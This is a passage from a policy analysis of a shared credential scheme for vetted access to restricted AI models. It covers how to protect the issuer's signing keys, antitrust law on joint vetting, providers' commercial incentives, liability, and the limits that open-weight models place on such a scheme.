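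Narrow scopes limit what someone can do with a stolen or false credential. If Maria's credential covers only malware analysis, a thief can't use it to write exploits. Requiring a separate statement from the client for each penetration test would also force an impostor to forge that statement or set up a fake client. This protection is limited, because an exploit written against a test server in the approved network will often work on the same software elsewhere. Services that accept credentials also have to enforce limits on the issuer. Microsoft's stolen key was meant for a narrow purpose, but the company's email service accepted it outside that purpose.

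### Protecting the issuer

Having several issuers can lower or raise the risk. It raises the risk when any issuer can vouch for anyone, because a breach at one issuer then gives an attacker a way into every provider. If each of four issuers has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 3.9%. The web had this problem in 2011, when browsers would accept a certificate for Google from a small Dutch company that Google had never hired.

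The benefit comes when each issuer covers its own field. Providers could accept statements about testing firms only from CREST, and statements about a university's biologists only from that university. A breach at the university would then let attackers issue false credentials for its biologists, but not for biologists elsewhere or for penetration testers. Holders approved by other issuers could also keep working while the university recovered.

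For the most dangerous tier, providers could require two issuers to approve each applicant. If each issuer wrongly approved 2% of impostors and their mistakes were independent, both would approve 0.04%. But applicants would go through two full reviews, which is the duplication that a shared credential was meant to remove.

Split signing authority protects the key itself. With a technique called a threshold signature, the key exists only as separate shares:

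1. Five organisations each create and hold one share, and nobody ever assembles the whole key.
2. The issuer sends them a credential to sign.
3. Each organisation that agrees produces a partial signature with its own share.
4. Any three partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature, which providers verify as usual.

A thief has to steal three of the five shares. If each organisation independently has a 5% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.12%. The real chance would be higher if all five ran the same software. The technique achieves nothing if the organisations automatically sign whatever the review system sends them. At least one of them should check the evidence, for example by confirming the accreditation with the body that granted it.

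Keeping the key offline is simpler and also works. DigiNotar's signing keys worked only after someone activated them with a smartcard. The company reported that the card for one of its eight servers stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion, so the intruder couldn't have signed anything with that server's keys. Some of the other servers were signing revocation lists automatically, so their keys were active and the intruder could use them.

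An issuer that renews thousands of credentials every week can't keep its only signing key offline, but it could use two keys. An offline key would sign each holder's yearly approval, including the holder's public key, and an online key would sign the weekly renewals. Providers would require both signatures. Someone who stole the online key could extend access for people who should have lost it, but couldn't create new users. The issuer should use a third key for status lists, so that the machine that publishes withdrawals can't approve anyone.

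Status lists alone don't protect against forged credentials. A forger can point a false credential at any list position that still contains a 0, and a provider that checks the list will conclude that the credential hasn't been revoked. DigiNotar had a similar weakness until 1 September 2011, when it changed its status service, which effectively revoked the remaining false certificates, including those nobody had identified. Providers need to confirm that the issuer has a record of the credential, as Chew's prototype does, or that a tamper-evident log contains it. An intruder who controls the issuer could add false entries to the log, but an auditor could then find them.

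Providers could also limit how quickly they accept new holders. An issuer that normally approves 20 firms a week probably has no legitimate reason to approve 500, so providers could refuse new holders above perhaps 40 a week until someone had phoned the issuer. An attacker could stay under the limit, but would then need months to create 500 false users, giving the issuer more time to notice approvals it had never made.

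Recovery would be easier if each provider recorded when it first accepted each credential. After a breach, it could suspend only the holders who first appeared after the intruder got in, instead of locking out every hospital and testing firm. That depends on knowing when the breach began, which Microsoft never established for its key. Without that knowledge, each provider would have to pick a cautiously early date and recheck everyone admitted since, starting with those who could do the most damage.

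## Competition law and the incentives to take part

Several defences against a compromised issuer work only if rival AI companies make rules together. They would have to agree on which issuers to accept, how quickly to admit new holders and when to lock someone out. Even companies that sincerely want to make their models safer can use such agreements to exclude customers or competitors, so competition law restricts these agreements. Each company would also need a commercial reason to join.

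### When rivals agree on whom to serve

A Lawfare article on safety cooperation between AI labs discusses Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act, the American law that bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are per se violations, which courts condemn without asking what harm they did. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to it. Anyone whose business suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

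A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, and courts have sometimes treated it as a per se violation of antitrust law. The Supreme Court confirmed in United States v. Colgate (1919) that a business acting alone may generally choose its own customers, so OpenAI can refuse the forty-tester firm for almost any reason. But if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to refuse every firm without a credential, a firm they turned away could challenge the agreement in court.

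A joint scheme could also leak business secrets. People who meet to decide which models need a credential may end up discussing release dates and prices. The system's records are sensitive too. If Anthropic could see that a bank had never presented its credential to another provider, it would know it needn't offer the bank a discount.

These risks grow with the strength of portability:

| Form of portability | What the providers agree on | Main competition risk |
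|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Which documents are useful | Slight, because each reviews and decides alone |
| Shared review | One reviewer, its standards and its fees | A biased reviewer, or leaks about customers |
| Shared approval | Whom all of them will serve | A group boycott |

### Four Supreme Court cases

In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), the maker of a gas burner sued the American Gas Association, which tested appliances and had twice denied Radiant's burner its seal of approval. Radiant said its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that some of its competitors influenced them. Gas utilities wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners, so customers couldn't use them. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court let it proceed because an agreement to withhold the gas would be a per se violation of antitrust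 law. The Court had to assume that Radiant's allegations were true, so its decision doesn't establish that the association treated Radiant unfairly.

The seal was so damaging because the utilities enforced it. AI providers that agreed to require a credential would be in the utilities' position, especially if an applicant's competitors had helped to write the requirements. Some applicants compete with the providers themselves. Anthropic runs Mythos inside its own code-scanning tool, so a startup that sells a rival scanner would need approval from a scheme that included its competitor.

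Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on direct telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange made its members cut the lines without notice, refused to tell Silver why and gave him no chance to reply. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the US Supreme Court held that this was a group boycott unless the Exchange's duty to regulate its members under federal securities law could justify it. The Court found that the duty could not justify it because the Exchange had denied Silver these basic procedures. A body that vetted AI users would have a weaker defence than the Exchange, because no statute requires it to police anyone.

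American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) shows how a competitor can misuse an honest organisation. The society, a non-profit, wrote a safety code for boilers that most states had adopted. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at McDonnell & Miller, the dominant manufacturer of such devices, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering them. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman to plan a question to the society, and the chairman then drafted the reply. The society sent the reply on its own letterhead. The reply implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it against Hydrolevel.

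The Court held the society liable, although it hadn't approved the plan and the volunteers hadn't acted for its benefit. A credential issuer would face the same risk, since most people who know enough to interpret its rules work for AI companies or testing firms. One of them could harm a competitor with a single letter about what counts as "internal use".

The Court became more tolerant in Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985). A buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The cooperative said it did so because the member had failed to report a change of ownership, which a credential holder should also have to report. The member said the real reason was that it sold wholesale as well as retail. The Court ruled that such an expulsion isn't a per se violation unless the group has market power or controls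 something that businesses need to compete. Otherwise a court must look at the expulsion's actual effects. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

Under that test, a scheme run by two minor providers would probably be safe, but one that included Anthropic and OpenAI might control something that professional testers can't do without. The Court has since reserved per se treatment mainly for powerful companies that use a boycott to weaken a competitor. That would help the providers, because most excluded firms would be customers rather than competitors. It wouldn't help them against the startup with the rival scanner, which does compete with them.

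### Rules for a lawful scheme

The four cases suggest five rules:

| Rule | What it would mean for a credential |
|---|---|
| Open membership | Any provider that meets the security requirements can join, and pays a fee that reflects the scheme's costs |
| Objective criteria | The issuer publishes its requirements and can point to the one an applicant failed |
| Independent issuer | Nobody who works for a provider or a competing applicant decides a case or interprets a rule |
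| Appeal | A refused applicant gets reasons, and someone new reviews the decision by a fixed date |
| Freedom to decide | Each provider may admit firms without the credential and refuse firms with it |

Letting each provider decide whom to serve is probably the most valuable of these, because a boycott requires an agreement not to serve someone. This freedom rules out pure shared approval. It also complicates the 72-hour suspension that would follow one provider's report of an attack, since the others would have agreed in advance to stop serving the accused firm. The risk would be lower if the issuer had to review the evidence before suspending the credential and each provider could choose whether to follow.

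Since 2004, Congress has required courts to apply the rule of reason to standards organisations whose procedures provide for openness, balanced interests, due process, appeals and consensus. An organisation that notifies the government also faces single rather than triple damages. The law covers both writing a standard and checking whether someone meets it, so a credential issuer might qualify. But it protects only the organisation, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still be exposed if they took part.

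### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Such an agreement can still be legal if it brings improvements, gives users a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions needed to achieve them and leaves enough competition in the market. The article can apply to American providers that do business in Europe, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violating it.

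The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat the terms for obtaining a quality mark as a kind of standard, and the terms for obtaining a credential fit that description well. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can help to set it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

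A Dutch foundation certified companies that hired out mobile cranes and forbade them to hire extra cranes from uncertified companies. The European Commission found this illegal, partly because the foundation didn't accept equivalent guarantees from other systems, and an EU court upheld that finding in SCK and FNK v Commission (1997). By that reasoning, a provider should remain free to accept a British tester who proves the same facts with a CHECK accreditation, even if the common issuer has never reviewed the tester's firm.

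### American guidance and the proposed exemption

American companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace them, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC's notice mentions information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors", and a credential scheme could involve both. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

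The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much anyway. Their general safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of a market, and Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly exceed that share in any market for restricted models.

Providers can still describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business review letter stating whether it intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that these replies often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have found a flaw that a rival needs to fix now. The delay matters much less for a credential scheme, which would itself take months to design.

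But lawyers' caution has limited cooperation between AI companies. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. The same companies agreed in 2025 to exchange safety information.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies need an exemption to coordinate a slower release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, and one suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. These answers are mildly encouraging for a credential, because a joint slowdown would restrict competition far more than shared vetting would.

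Another expert cited National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), which limits the defences companies can raise. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. Providers would therefore do better to defend a credential by showing that it cuts costs and lets customers try a rival's model sooner.

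Even a favourable letter from the government wouldn't stop private lawsuits. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit in September that accused the four companies of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint shows that somebody is willing to sue, though it doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors exchange technical signs of an attack and help one another respond without antitrust risk. It would probably cover a warning that a thief is using Maria's stolen key from a particular internet address, but probably not a warning that her firm seems untrustworthy. The Act doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists.

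The Act is also an unreliable foundation. It lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and again briefly at the end of January 2026 (Center for a New American Security, 2026). A stopgap law in September extended it only to 11 December (Defense One, 2026). Banks and utilities want protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, which has led to what Roll Call described as a stalemate (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

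A bill introduced in July would create a similar protection for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, covers risks that include helping someone to develop a biological or an offensive cyber weapon. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about those risks. The bill states that this doesn't permit boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of price information.
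- Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

The provision on limiting use could plausibly cover an agreement to reserve exploit-writing models for credential holders. The bill's express exclusion of boycotts applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, so this reading might also protect shared approval. But the protection is an affirmative defence, so someone could still sue the companies. They would then have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the listed risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose.

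Under existing law, the best arguments for a shared credential are that it saves costs and makes switching easier. Under the bill's test, those benefits could be evidence of a commercial purpose, which would forfeit protection. Companies would have to choose their defence early, because a document that supported one defence could undermine the other. The bill would also keep the notices to the Justice Department secret, so a firm that lost access couldn't read the agreement that had excluded it.

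Congress hasn't passed the bill. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the idea became more contentious in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion about a much broader request, but his concern would still apply to a credential that new providers couldn't afford to support.

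An article in Just Security argues that legislation is urgent because agency guidance can't bind private plaintiffs. People who helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute wrote the article. The argument is strong for a sudden security threat, but the five rules and a business review letter would probably be enough for shared review with an independent issuer.

### The case against private gatekeepers

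Letting each company choose its own customers can also distort competition. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that opaque decisions about early access can turn AI developers into market gatekeepers. If a developer gives one bank early use of a model that finds flaws in banking software, that bank can repair its systems and advertise its security while its rivals wait. If the developer doesn't explain its choice, the rivals can't tell whether they posed a risk or just lacked the right contacts.

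The paper also makes a security argument. Power grids, telephone networks and factories run different software, and no AI developer knows all of it, so a developer that chooses partners privately will leave some industries unprotected. The Comcast employees compare this with the early years of vulnerability research, before researchers and software makers had settled rules for reporting a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it. They propose similar public rules for early access, under the name Responsible Advanced Access. The rules would set out:

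- who is eligible and how to apply
- what participants must do, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn
- in what order access expands
- who coordinates the process
- what counts as misuse and what penalties follow

Comcast runs the kind of network that would qualify, so the paper's conclusions suit its interests. The argument about secrecy is nonetheless convincing, because a rejected company can't correct a mistake nobody has explained. The same argument applies to the government's selection of trusted partners.

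The best reply is that providers are held responsible for their own models. If an approved customer uses Claude to attack a hospital, the victims will blame Anthropic. When the Commerce Department objected to two Anthropic models in June, it sent its letter to Anthropic. The company also knows its models' weaknesses better than an outside committee could. If a committee could force it to admit a customer, Anthropic would bear the consequences of a decision it hadn't made.

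This reply justifies leaving the final decision with the provider, but not keeping the criteria secret. A provider can publish its requirements and explain its refusals while keeping the final say. Aspen Digital's proposal would be riskier under competition law if developers decided together which companies got access first. It suggests several existing bodies that could convene the process, including NIST, but leaves open who would make the decisions.

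### Who would join

A shared credential would save every provider some reviewing, but it would also make it easier for customers to switch providers. Suppose a leading provider has 700 vetted firms and a challenger has 300, and each firm pays its provider $100,000 a year. Suppose also that sharing saves $2,000 on each firm's annual review, and that 5% of each provider's customers switch to the other because getting a second approval has become easy.

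| | Leader | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Saved review costs | $1.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Customers lost | 35 | 15 |
| Customers gained | 15 | 35 |
| Change in revenue | −$2 million | +$2 million |

These invented figures show why the leader and the challenger would feel differently about joining. The challenger saves money and gains revenue. The leader gains only if its profit on each customer is less than 70% of what the customer pays, since its savings are 70% of its lost revenue. If many more customers switched, the leader would lose even with a low profit margin.

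The calculation assumes that firms use one provider at a time. Security firms have good reasons to use several, because one model may find flaws that another misses, and any provider may suddenly withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do in June. If easier vetting mostly led firms to add a second provider, the challenger would gain customers without the leader losing any. The extent to which existing customers would switch providers rather than add one is probably the most important commercial unknown, and a small trial could measure it.

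Anthropic and OpenAI have already paid to build their own vetting programmes, so a shared credential might help their competitors more. A provider that had never vetted security testers could avoid much of the cost of learning how. This is an argument for charging providers a fee each time they check a credential, and for paying whoever did the original vetting. Otherwise every provider would prefer to leave the vetting to a competitor.

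Careful providers have a reason to help latecomers. If a rival offers a comparable model with little vetting, impatient testers and attackers will go there. A good, inexpensive credential would remove the rival's excuse for vetting so little. Cloud companies might also push for a shared credential. Amazon, for example, sells both Claude and OpenAI's models, and a customer who needs only one approval can start paying for both sooner. But Amazon also makes its own models, so it shouldn't run the issuer.

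Providers with different attitudes to risk could still accept the same credential, because each could apply its own tests to the facts in it. But each extra test reduces the saving. If a cautious provider repeated half of the shared review, the $2,000 saving in the example would fall to roughly $1,000, before the issuer's fee.

### Who pays when a credential is wrong

OpenAI already passes some of its legal risk to the institutions in its biology programme, which accept liability for misuse through a promise called an indemnity. If a university's researcher used the model to cause harm and the victims sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the university to pay.

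The university made this promise only to OpenAI, so a second provider that accepted the credential would need its own contract. The university might reasonably refuse, since one dishonest researcher could then lead to claims from five providers. An indemnity also protects a provider only up to the amount the organisation can pay. A large university might be able to pay for a serious accident, but a firm with forty testers couldn't compensate a hospital chain for weeks of closure.

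The indemnity also doesn't cover mistakes by the issuer. Suppose CREST wrongly accredited a criminal firm and two AI companies relied on that accreditation. No sensible organisation would act as issuer if it had to pay for all the resulting harm, but an issuer that paid nothing would have less reason to be careful. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that its own checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and an outside issuer would want to include a similar disclaimer.

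As a compromise, the web's certificate industry has allowed issuers to limit their liability. For certificates that involve a fuller check of the company behind a website, the limit can be $2,000 per certificate for each customer or relying party. That would be trivial next to the damage from a serious cyber attack. An issuer of AI credentials could accept a higher limit and buy insurance, but insurers would struggle to set a price without a record of past losses. They would also want an overall limit, because one stolen signing key could produce hundreds of claims at once.

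The relying provider would therefore bear most of the loss. That is tolerable if the provider can make its own checks and refuse anyone it doubts. Shared approval would be a bad deal for the provider, which would carry the risk without controlling who is admitted. A provider would probably accept a credential for lower-risk work first, and wait for some years of evidence before accepting it for exploit writing.

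### The limit set by open-weight models

No credential can restrict a model that people run on their own computers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Just Security reports that the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, an attacker whom every provider rejects in December will be able to download a comparable model by the following summer and remove its safeguards.

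A credential therefore controls access to a temporary lead. The lead is still valuable because defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools, and each new model creates a new lead. A testing firm that already uses OpenAI's models and needs three weeks to get Anthropic's approval for client work loses about a tenth of Anthropic's lead of six and a half months (about 28 weeks). If a shared credential cut the wait to a few days, the firm would keep nearly all of the lead.

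The gap is an average, and it could be wider for the hardest exploits. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, though criminals can rent it. Restricting access could widen the gap by making distillation harder. But White House official Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable. Fable is open to the public, so vetting Mythos users more carefully wouldn't have prevented that.

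A restriction by one company would also not be enough if a rival released a comparable model to everyone, because a distiller needs only one source. All the leading providers would have to restrict their models together, and Just Security warns that courts might treat this as an agreement to limit output, which could be a per se violation. Shared vetting avoids that problem if each provider still decides for itself what to restrict and for how long.

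Providers should also relax restrictions as open models gain the same abilities. Once anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, vetting people for that work delays honest testers and stops few attackers. A provider could then move the work from its upper tier to its entry tier, so reviewers would have more time for applicants who want the newest models.

Open models also affect how competition law would apply. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a court would ask whether the providers controlled something that an excluded firm needed. Six months after a release, the providers could point to a free open model as an alternative, but by then they would have trouble arguing that safety required the exclusion. In the first months, the safety argument is strongest and exclusion harms a testing firm most. An appeal that took three months would use up nearly half of that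 time, so a scheme would need to decide appeals within a week or two.
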